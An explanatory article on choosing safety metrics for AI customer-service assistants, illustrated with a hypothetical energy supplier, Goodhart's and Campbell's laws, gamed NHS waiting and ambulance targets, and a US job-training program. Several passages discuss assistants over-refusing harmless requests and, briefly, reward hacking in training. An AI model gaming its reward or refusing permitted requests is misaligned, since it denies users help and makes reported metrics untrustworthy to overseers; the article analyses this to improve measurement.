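# Choosing safety metrics for AI assistants: how targets are gamed and which measures hold up

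## What are safety metrics for an AI assistant, and what does it mean to game them?

A safety metric is a number a company uses to judge whether its AI assistant avoids or reduces harm to users and other people. Common examples are the share of requests the assistant declines, the share of customers who never reach staff, and the number of cases the assistant passes to someone who can act on them. Hospitals, schools and police forces have worked to similar targets for decades, and researchers have documented many cases in which the numbers improved but the service did not.

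A deployed assistant is the whole system that users talk to in a live product, including the language model, its filters and human reviewers. After a pilot at Singapore's government technology agency, *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safety at this level, because the instructions, document search and filters that developers put around a model can make its answers more or less safe.

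### A month of traffic

A hypothetical gas and electricity supplier has an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations in a month. In 1,500 of them, the assistant transfers the customer to staff. In another 500, the customer asks for a person, waits in a queue and gives up. A further 1,400 end with the assistant saying, in a stock reply, that it did not understand. The other 6,600 end with the assistant asking "Did that solve your problem?", and 3,000 customers answer yes while 3,600 do not respond.

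Those conversations contain 25,000 requests, and the assistant declines 750 of them. Reviewers read all 25,000 and judge 500 to be harmful, such as asking how to bypass a gas meter. The assistant declines 450 of the harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, such as asking how to reset a prepayment meter.

In 60 of the conversations, the customer needs staff urgently because they smell gas or the supplier is about to cut off power to a house where someone depends on a ventilator. Twenty of these 60 customers do not reach staff.

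| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | 8,500 conversations that never reached staff | 10,000 conversations | 85% |
| Escalation rate | 1,500 conversations that went to staff | 10,000 conversations | 15% |
| Resolution rate | 6,600 conversations that ended in "yes" or silence | 10,000 conversations | 66% |
| Refusal rate | 750 refusals | 25,000 requests | 3% |
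| Over-refusal rate | 300 refusals of harmless requests | 24,500 harmless requests | 1.2% |
| Prevalence of urgent need | 60 urgent conversations | 10,000 conversations | 0.6% |

The reported rate depends heavily on what a company agrees to count. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts any conversation that does not end in escalation as deflected, even if it ends in the default reply. That gives the 85%. Zendesk also offers a stricter count, which requires that the assistant understood the last message and that nobody attempted an escalation, and this gives 66% for the invented month. In its guidance for people who build assistants with Copilot Studio, Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the customer answers yes to a closing question or does not answer it. If the supplier required a "yes", its resolution rate would fall from 66% to 30%. Microsoft also notes that each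 organization defines deflection differently.

Companies can check these metrics against others. A recontact rate is the share of users who return with the same problem within a set time. If 1,320 of the 6,600 customers with "resolved" problems came back within a week, the rate would be 20%. Microsoft's library of metrics measures the opposite, first-contact resolution, over seven days and rates it the clearest sign that the assistant solved the problem. A paired measure is two metrics that a company reports together so that gaming one worsens the score on the other. The supplier could report the share of harmful requests that its assistant answered (50 of 500) beside the over-refusal rate. An assistant that declined everything would score perfectly on the first and terribly on the second. Deflection and escalation do not work as a pair, because on the loose definition they always add up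 to 100%.

Deflection began as a cost measure. Microsoft estimates that a call to human support costs $5 to $10, while an assistant session that resolves a request costs about 50 cents. It also mentions shorter waits, which benefit a customer with a simple question about a bill. Deflection becomes a safety matter when the assistant keeps a customer who needs human help from reaching staff. In the invented month, each of the twenty urgent customers who got no help counts as a success, and at Microsoft's prices the supplier saved between $90 and $190 on them. If the assistant had kept all 60 urgent customers from staff, the deflection rate would have risen slightly, to 85.4%.

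Most companies can't read every conversation, so they usually estimate prevalence from a sample. A random sample of 500 conversations from this month would contain about three urgent ones, and about one of the twenty that went wrong.

### From metric to target

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies one evaluation criterion, and warns evaluators not to confuse the metric with the criterion.

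The 2025 framework adds that if they do, they can no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal. The supplier's goal is for customers to get the help they need, and its deflection rate is one rough proxy for that.

A target is a level of a metric that people are rewarded for reaching or punished for missing. If the supplier pays its support team a bonus for 80% deflection, 80% is a target. Gaming means improving the number while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, describes gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point" and includes neglecting work that no target covers.

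### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart tells this story in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The law comes from his remark at a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his July 1975 paper on British monetary management. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases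 to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording.

The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion in the same decade, from studying how governments evaluate their programs. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some officers failed to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. The pressure also distorted sentencing, because some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

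Campbell's law and Goodhart's law describe different failures. According to Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell saw participants exploit metrics, while Goodhart saw inference about a system break down when its rules changed. Suppose that last year most of the supplier's chats that ended without staff had also ended with a solved problem, because the assistant transferred everyone it could not help. If the team then tunes it to transfer fewer people, deflection no longer predicts solved problems, even though nobody has cheated. This is an example of Goodhart's law. If the team also hides the transfer button to protect its bonus, the service itself gets worse, which is an example of Campbell's law. In practice, people use the names loosely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that the term may now be used so broadly that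 its meaning is ambiguous, and note that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

Selection alone can also make a metric misleading. In Manheim's basketball example, height correlates with skill, but among the tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest. For the same reason, a supplier that tries twenty versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the highest deflection rate probably won't have picked the most helpful version.

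### Three kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood take their vocabulary from the history of Soviet planning.

- A ratchet effect occurs when people hold back because good results this year raise next year's target. Soviet factory directors had a saying that a wise one fulfils 105% of the plan and never 125%; a support team that could reach 90% deflection might likewise stop at 82%.
- A threshold effect is a crowding of results just on the passing side of a cut-off. Reviewers with 24 hours to open a flagged conversation start opening most of them in the twenty-third hour, including those they used to open at once.
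- Output distortion means meeting a target at the cost of work that matters but that nobody measures. The supplier's team could put three more menus in front of the transfer button, which raises deflection while urgent customers take longer to reach a person, a delay that nobody times.

The obvious remedy for each problem makes the other worse. If managers base each team's target on its own past results, good teams have less reason to drift down to a common standard, but every team has more reason to hold back. Setting one target for all teams has the opposite effect.

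### Error, gaming and falsified data

A metric can be wrong without anyone gaming it. Suppose the supplier replaces its reviewers with a program that detects refusals. The program catches 95% of the 750 real refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the 24,250 requests that the assistant answered. It will report about 955 refusals, a rate of 3.8% instead of 3%. This measurement error would be the same size if no one's pay depended on the result. Goh and colleagues advise organizations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human judgments.

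Gaming is harder to detect from head office. If the supplier's target is 80% and the dashboard shows 85%, Bevan and Hood's analysis allows four explanations. The service may be good throughout. The chats may be fine while the telephone line, which has no target, deteriorates. Chats may end without staff but leave customers without the help they needed. Or the true figure may be 75%, and someone has hidden it by exploiting a vague definition or inventing data. A head office that does not know how its teams behave cannot tell from the report which explanation is correct.

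Bevan and Hood put vague definitions and invented data under one heading, but the difference matters to an auditor. Manheim reserves the word "cheating" for explicit rule-breaking. If the rules don't mention queues, a manager who logs queue dropouts as resolved is gaming within the rules, while one who deletes those customers' records has falsified data. An audit against the company's own definitions should catch the deletion but will pass the relabelling.

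### Who can distort an assistant's number

Manheim advises anyone designing a metric to ask who can change or manipulate the data. For an assistant, the first candidates are product managers, who often control both the product and the metric's definition. The supplier's manager could raise the reported figure from 66% to 85% by switching from Zendesk's strict count to its loose one, and no customer would notice a difference. The manager's superiors may not object, since Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it and may overlook manipulation by those they supervise.

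Vendors can also have a reason to game a metric if they are paid by results. Fin, a customer-service assistant from Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome". One kind of outcome is an "assumed resolution", in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's help page, this includes frustrated customers who just leave. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it does not bill when Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to a person. Still, a vendor on these terms earns more when an unhappy customer leaves quietly than when that customer asks for a human.

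Reviewers can also change a metric, because they decide what was harmful. If the supplier's reviewers relabelled 100 of the 300 refusals of harmless requests as justified, the over-refusal rate would drop from 1.2% to 0.8%.

People in all these jobs have different motives. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who volunteer their failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise nor hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the organization's goals but game when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they do. A target can change how many people are in each group, as honest staff learn how honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

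The last source of distortion is the training process. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that a measure used in training is the target by definition.

### How far the comparison with public services holds

Public services are a useful comparison because their targets work the same way. Bevan and Hood describe a system in which a central authority specifies measurable results, monitors them and attaches consequences. A hospital with a waiting-time target fits that description, and so does a support team with a deflection target. Public services also have a long record that outsiders could check, for instance by asking English patients how long they had waited. Thomas and Uminsky drew on that record in 2020, citing Bevan and Hood's hospital cases in their argument about AI's reliance on metrics.

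The comparison is weak in some places. A supplier can rewrite its assistant's instructions in an afternoon, much faster than a hospital can change, so a distortion can come and go between two quarterly reports. The same speed makes it easy to test a new metric on a random half of users. The supplier can also keep a transcript of all 10,000 conversations, whereas police records omit any complaint that an officer doesn't write down. But the transcript stops when the chat closes, so it won't show whether the customer who smelled gas got out of the house.

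Developers can examine an AI assistant's incentives more directly than anyone can examine a nurse's motives, because they can inspect the reward model, the program that scores the assistant's answers during training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this access to build an index for each quality of an answer, such as accuracy or pleasantness. The index is the weight that the trained model in effect gives the quality, divided by the weight its developers want it to have. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, an index below one predicts before release that the model will neglect that quality. The developers' own weights still have to come from experts or user studies, and a supplier that never thought to ask about ventilators would have no weight to enter for them.

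## How were public-service targets gamed, and did they also do good?

The best-documented case comes from England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Patients had faced long waits for planned operations for about 40 years when the government set targets in 2000 to end them. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Inspectors and researchers later found that records had been rewritten and that patients had lost their sight. They also found good evidence that some of the targets shortened waits and saved lives.

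### Star ratings

From 2001 the Department of Health gave every hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) an annual score of zero to three stars. Ratings for ambulance trusts followed in 2002, and by the middle of the decade about 600 organizations had them. Each score combined about 50 measures. Poor results on a few "key targets", mostly about waiting, could be enough to give a trust a low score, and a wider "balanced scorecard" helped to decide which trusts got the top score.

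Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control, while those with none could expect humiliation. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, a newspaper with a circulation of over three million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine zero-rated hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform.

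Bevan and Hamblin argue that this kind of damage to reputation is what makes a measurement system work. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues, who publicized a report on the quality of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, gave managers at other hospitals a private report, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly more effort to improve than the other two groups. Their managers acted because they were worried about how the hospital looked, not because they had lost business. Patients did not move away from the low scorers.

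Bevan and Hamblin accept that a system that gives people a reason to take it seriously probably also gives them a reason to game it, so the same pressure produces both improvement and gaming.

### England against the rest of the UK

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took control of their health services in 1999 and chose not to rank hospitals in public or sack managers over targets. In Wales and Scotland, auditors and other reviewers even reported a perception that failing organizations got extra money. Researchers could therefore compare four similar health services, of which only England's had star ratings.

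At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reportedly had virtually nobody who had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. Bevan and Hood put the equivalent share of the waiting list at 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Ambulance services in all four UK countries had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The English average passed 75% in 2003, while the other three countries stayed below 60%. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those targets too. The comparison is a little unfair to Scotland and Northern Ireland, whose deadlines for reaching 75% came four to six years after England's.

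A comparison within England avoids that problem. In 2000–01, before ambulance trusts had star ratings, 3 of 32 trusts met the category A target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one trust reached 75% on those calls in each of the two years. The ratings clearly raised the figure they covered, but these results don't show whether ambulances were arriving sooner or staff were only recording that they were.

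### The ambulance clock

The Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected English health services, counted how many calls each ambulance trust had reached at each response time. If nobody alters the records, the count falls gradually and a little unevenly as times get longer. At one service, inspectors learned that staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. The commission then re-examined the data from every English ambulance service and found signs of the same thing in about a third of trusts, including some where the count spiked sharply at eight minutes.

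The commission's analysts tested whether a break at eight minutes could be due to chance. They fitted a line to the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict how many would be answered between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the predicted range. The shape of the whole distribution also mattered. One trust had a spike at every minute because its staff often rounded times to the nearest minute. This was bad record-keeping, and the commission did not count it as gaming.

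The corrections explain only part of the improvement. The commission estimated that even the most dramatic ones raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, whereas reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial improvements.

They were more troubled by the definition of an urgent call. Each trust decided for itself which calls were category A, or life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Suppose a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 70 of them in time. If the control room afterwards downgrades seven of the 30 late ones, the trust can report 70 out of 93, or 75%, without any ambulance arriving sooner. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues did this, though the commission found hard evidence of it only once. Honest differences of judgment may account for much of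 the range. Even so, 75% at a trust that puts half its emergency calls in category A isn't comparable to 75% at a trust that puts one in ten there. Trusts also disagreed about when to start timing a response.

Other responses changed the service itself. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes, leaving rural patients to wait longer. Urgent requests from family doctors did not count as category A, so control rooms could put those patients behind less serious cases that did. Staff complained that managers would treat a response that took 8.01 minutes as a failure even if the crew saved the patient.

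Exposure did not stop trusts from altering their records. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately for the most serious calls. Some had changed the urgency of a call after the job was done. Another audit found that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the trust had changed its leadership at least twice since. England did not replace the eight-minute target until long afterwards.

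### Four hours in the emergency department

English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, according to the National Audit Office. The departments treated more people over the same period, and the auditors found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

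Fewer patients reported getting through A&E within four hours than official figures showed. In 2004/05 the official share was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had got through in that time. Two years earlier, 139 of 158 trusts officially got 90% of their patients through in time, while 69% of surveyed patients said they had.

Gaming may not explain the whole gap. People misjudge how long they have waited, and the National Audit Office found weaknesses in how departments recorded time, partly because some of their computer systems were over ten years old. The patients' figure rose by eight points in two years. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, though probably by less than the government reported.

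Some of the gap may come from practices that Bevan and Hood collected from inspections and surveys of doctors:

- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured performance, and some canceled planned operations. Emergency patients got faster care in that period, at the expense of people waiting for surgery.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the door until they were confident of seeing them within four hours.
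- A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Staff at one trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

The number of patients leaving also peaked at four hours, much less sharply than the ambulance times did at eight minutes.

Holding patients in ambulances was probably the most dangerous of these, because a crew parked outside a hospital can't answer another call. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 newspaper report that linked a teenage boy's death to a two-hour ambulance delay. Bevan and Hamblin blame the system for rating each health service separately, which let a hospital protect its own score at the expense of the local ambulance trust's and lose nothing when its queue made ambulances late.

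Family doctors also had a target, to see patients within 48 hours. Many local health bodies responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair about this during the 2005 election campaign, and he apparently had not known.

### Waiting lists and the Bristol eye clinic

Some hospitals were adjusting their waiting lists before star ratings began. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had done so inappropriately, three of them for about three years or longer, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records in all. The cases ranged from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts found the problem themselves, and the other five cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which checked NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts and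 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Bristol Eye Hospital could meet its target without falsifying anything, because the target covered only a patient's first outpatient appointment. The hospital met it by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, although people with conditions such as glaucoma need regular checks for years and can permanently lose their sight without them. Clinical incident forms filled in by staff showed that 25 patients had lost vision over two years. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reports that some of them went blind and others lost part of their sight. Bevan and Hood, who take the case from the Public Administration Select Committee's *On target?* (2003), think the true number was probably higher.

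According to Hansard (2004), the official record of debates, the committee's chair, Tony Wright, complained to Parliament that within a day the press had reported tens of victims as hundreds, and then thousands. In the same speech, he apologized to the hospital's medical director, whom news programs had pressed on how many people he had blinded that week.

Harm like this also had causes other than the target. A survey of all the UK's consultant eye doctors, published by the Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2017), found that delayed treatment and follow-up might be causing up to 22 patients a month to lose their sight. The college attributed the delays to rising demand, as earlier diagnosis and better treatments brought in more patients. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English health care, has described a 34-year-old woman who lost sight after delays to her glaucoma follow-ups.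 Eye clinics would probably have been short of appointments even without the target. In Bristol, the target determined who went without, because it set a deadline only for new patients.

A hospital's star rating did not reliably show how good a particular clinical service was. Bevan and Hood note that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and a trust with no stars could contain an excellent one. They cite a study that found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

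### What a met target could mean

A met target could have any of four explanations, as with the gas supplier's deflection rate, and the English cases include an example of each.

| Situation behind the reported figure | English example | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| The service improved, with no loss elsewhere | Faster planned operations, with no drop in other care that researchers could detect | Researchers compared England with Scotland |
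| The service met the target by neglecting work that nobody measured | Bristol Eye Hospital delayed its follow-up appointments | Staff filed incident forms, and a surgeon told MPs |
| Staff met the target in a way that defeated its purpose | Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the door | Inspectors visited |
| The service missed the target and staff altered the data | Ambulance staff rewrote response times | Inspectors studied individual times, and later whistle-blowers came forward |

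Nobody knows how common each situation was. Most of the data came from the organizations being rated, and nobody systematically audited the data. Central monitoring units ran some statistical checks for completeness and consistency, but evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly from particular inquiries and anecdotes. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, the share of organizations that gamed a target ranges from 7% (the three trusts out of 41) to 33% (the ambulance services). Those studies looked at different targets in different ways, so the range is a poor guide to the health service as a whole. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that they cannot tell how far the dramatic improvements were genuine.

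Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to check the waiting-time data, because ministers wanted to announce shorter waits and an audit might have undermined the claim. They call this a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. They wanted to fix the target system rather than scrap it, and they suggest regular audits of the data and less predictable checks.

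### Evidence that the targets helped

Wright told Parliament that almost none of the committee's witnesses wanted to abolish targets, though many had strong reservations. People who ran hospitals, schools and police forces kept saying that targets gave them a focus. The chief constable of Thames Valley said a target had energized the whole force to reduce robbery. Those were managers' impressions, but economists have since tested whether patients benefited.

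Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, studied waits for planned operations. England's limit on these waits fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics. Using hospital records from 1997 to 2004, excluding 1999 as a transition year, they compared the change in English waits with the change in Scottish ones. By this comparison, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days.

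Much of that difference came from waits getting longer in Scotland. After allowing for a yearly trend assumed to be the same in both countries, the estimates imply that the 90th-percentile wait rose by about 48 days in Scotland and fell by about seven in England. The average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and barely changed in England. So the full 55 days are a benefit only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. There is some support for this, since waits in the two countries had followed similar trends before the policy, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later followed the same path as Scotland's.

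Propper and colleagues also looked for the damage that critics had predicted. They found no drop in emergency admissions, which might have suggested that hospitals were neglecting other work, and no sign that surgeons were sending patients home early. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no sign of worse care in death rates and similar measures. Hospitals did manipulate their lists by suspending some patients and removing others so that their waits no longer counted. Propper and colleagues conclude that this did not harm patients' health on the measures they examined, but those measures could not have detected harm like the lost eyesight in Bristol.

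Scotland's health service later caught up with England's after the Scottish government strengthened accountability for targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research. Bevan had helped develop the star ratings while on secondment to the Commission for Health Improvement, so he was not a neutral observer. But a separate team, Propper and colleagues, also found that the English targets worked.

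Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour target using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They looked for two kinds of side effect: less effort on unmeasured work and results that only appeared better. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects that critics had proposed.

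That finding is hard to reconcile with the trolleys in hallways, though the two don't quite contradict each other. Bevan and Hood collected cases, which show that gaming happened but not how often. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across the whole country, and their study could easily have missed a practice that was confined to a few hospitals or left no trace in the data.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that a target saved lives. It uses data on 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government required departments to get 95% of patients through within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed this target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

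Gruber and colleagues could not compare waits before and after the target, because no systematic data existed from before, or compare hospitals with and without it, because every hospital in England had the same rule. Instead, they used the spike in patients leaving just before four hours, which was far larger than a smooth distribution would allow. They fitted a curve to the visits that ended well before or after the four-hour mark to estimate when everyone would have left without a deadline. The target cut time in the department by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed past it.

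It was harder to work out how this affected patients. Deaths among people who left just before four hours could differ from the expected number because doctors treated them differently, or because the target had changed which patients were in that group. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues assumed that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to the late patients whom they did not hurry. They checked this using characteristics that doctors could not change. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they had arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

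After that adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower, a fall of 14%. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14% figure in the version they published in 2023. The effect shrank to about 3% after a year.

The same doctors were also gaming the target, in a loose sense. They became 12% more likely to admit a patient to the hospital, but the extra admissions led to no detectable increase in procedures or days on a ward. Gruber and colleagues think most of these admissions were placeholders to stop the clock. The extra admissions raised the government's spending on patients by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000, which is cheap by American standards and near the upper limit of what Britain usually pays.

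Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that faster treatment saved lives and that the extra admissions were mostly a waste. Among patients with more serious diagnoses, the target cut waits and deaths by more than it did among other patients, but it did not raise admissions by more. When wards were crowded, doctors had less room to admit extra patients, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes another study that links long waits to deaths. It covered more than five million English patients between 2016 and 2018 and found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived.

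False records are unlikely to explain the result. Staff who invent times tend to favor certain final digits, and on that test fewer than 1% of records looked wrong. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12 and were penalized, which would be odd if they could have changed a few recorded times. But these records date from several years after the survey in which only 77% of patients said they had got through within four hours, so they can't show whether the official figure of 96% was accurate. The data count waiting time only from when a patient enters the department, so they leave out any time spent in an ambulance outside. And because hospitals had already hired staff and bought computer systems to track waits, the study measures what the deadline added to those changes, not the effect of the whole policy.

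The LSE summary concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. It adds that when the number is only a proxy, as it often is in policing, gaming can leave the service worse than before. This rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. The summary's example of a measure that is hard to game is ambulance response times, but about a third of English ambulance trusts had rewritten theirs.

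## What happened when organizations replaced a gamed target?

Replacing a gamed target usually stops the trick everybody knows about. Researchers have seldom followed an organization past the first replacement, so it is harder to say whether gaming stops altogether. The longest record comes from a US job-training program whose overseers rewrote its measures several times over about 20 years, as staff found ways around them.

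### A job-training program and its proxy

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centers trained poor people and others who had trouble finding work. The centers chose whom to admit and what training to give, such as courses for nursing assistants and security guards or help with writing a résumé. In return for this freedom, the US Department of Labor judged the centers on results, and those that beat their targets got larger budgets. In 1987 the award averaged 7% of a center's budget, and the largest came to nearly 60% (Courty and Marschke, 2011, *The JTPA Incentive System*).

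Congress wanted the program to raise people's earnings over their working lives by more than the training cost. To measure that, the department needed to know what each trainee would have earned without the training. A randomized trial can estimate this, but one that covered only 16 centers took seven years and cost over $21 million. So the department used a proxy, the share of people leaving the program who had a job on the day their center closed their file.

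### Trainees who never left

The department had tried this kind of measure in the last years of an earlier program, before any money depended on it. Centers decided when to close a trainee's file, and a trainee without a job counted as a failure only once the file was closed. The department found that some files stayed open for two or three years after the trainee's last contact with the program. If a center trained 100 people and 50 found work, it could report an employment rate of 83% by closing those 50 files and only ten of the others.

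For the 1982 program, the department added a rule requiring centers to close the file of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. The department deliberately allowed some delay so that staff had time to help people find jobs after a course ended.

### Picking the best day

Centers used the 90 days to choose when to report, as Courty and Marschke show in *Making Government Accountable* (2003). If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the center typically closed the file that day, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise, it waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. This timing produced the highest possible score. If centers had been required to report on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower on average.

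The jobs were real, and a course may well have helped a trainee find one eight weeks later. But people in the program often moved in and out of work, so someone who worked for two weeks out of three months could count the same as someone with a steady job.

At the end of each fiscal year, centers typically still had open files on people who had finished training but had no job, and they also had to choose when to close these files. For example, a center with a target of 64% might have closed 1,000 files, 650 of them for people with jobs, and have 40 of these unemployed people's files still open. Its rate is 65%. Closing the 40 files would lower it to 62.5% and lose the award, so the center holds them until the new year. A center with 750 successes can close all 40, finish at 72% and avoid carrying them into the next year. A center at 50% can also close its open files, because it will miss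 the target anyway.

Courty and Marschke found that centers closed these files sooner when the centers were doing very well or very badly against their targets, which is hard to explain as a way of helping trainees.

The timing may also have made the training worse. The centers that used it most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think watching the caseload for the right moment took staff away from training, and they conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that the practice harmed the program's true goal. But some of this correlation could come from badly run centers that both trained people poorly and chased their numbers.

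### Support that stopped in the third month

Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, suggested that the measure was leading centers to place trainees in jobs quickly, with no lasting effect on their skills. In 1990 the department began to phase out measures taken on the day a file closed and gave more weight to how trainees were doing three months later. States had been able to choose some of these follow-up measures since 1988, and after 1992 every measure of trainees' results was a follow-up measure.

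This made timing tricks less useful, because a center could still choose when to close a file but not whether the person would have a job 13 weeks later. One of the new measures counted the weeks a trainee had worked over the whole period, so having a job on a single day was no longer enough to count as a success.

In early 1994, Courty and Marschke phoned managers at 16 centers to ask how they had responded. Three centers declined, and 11 answered the questions about follow-up. Nine of the 11 said that their staff had started tracking trainees until the follow-up date. One center called people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another called in week 10 and tried to get anyone who was out of work into a job by week 13. Some centers offered childcare, transport or a clothing allowance, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on. The managers said that after the third month they offered no more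 job placement or counseling and did not contact the trainee again.

Some of this support helped trainees. A parent who gets childcare for the first three months of a job is more likely to keep the job, and the old measure gave centers no reason to provide childcare. Courty and Marschke accept that some of the support may have had lasting benefits, but they suspect that the new measures may only have shifted the centers' attention to a date three months later. Their evidence is thin, because most of the managers answered from memory and nobody measured how many trainees lost their jobs in the fourth month.

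An AI assistant's recontact rate has a similar weakness. If a company counts only customers who come back within seven days, a stopgap that lasts eight days scores as well as a permanent fix.

### The cost measure

The program also judged centers on cost, by dividing a center's spending by the number of trainees who had a job when their file closed. Budgets were fixed, so centers improved this figure by getting more people into jobs with the same money. That favored short, cheap help with job searches over long courses. The department dropped the measure from 1990 and banned states from using it after 1992. It explained that cost standards had had the "unintended effect of constraining the provision of longer-term training programs". Lobbying against the measure by companies that sold classroom training may also have influenced the decision.

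Removing the cost measure took away a useful check, because the program's other measures were averages, which a center can raise by admitting fewer people. For example, if a center spends $1 million training 500 people and 300 get jobs, its employment rate is 60% and each job costs about $3,300. If it spends the same money on the 250 most promising applicants and 175 get jobs, its rate rises to 70%, but each job costs about $5,700. The cost measure would have penalized the second plan. Without it, the second plan scores higher, even though 125 fewer people get jobs.

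In *The JTPA Incentive System*, Courty and Marschke argue that dropping the measure gave centers another reason to enroll fewer people. Some states had already tried to counter this kind of incentive. In 1987 and 1988, Mississippi paid part of its award money to centers that had spent at least 85% of their budgets.

### The 1998 law

Congress replaced the program with the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which took effect in 2000. One of the problems it addressed was cream-skimming, or choosing applicants who will score well rather than those whom training will help most. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, Courty and Marschke found that between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started. Many still had the same job at the end and counted as successes under the old measure.

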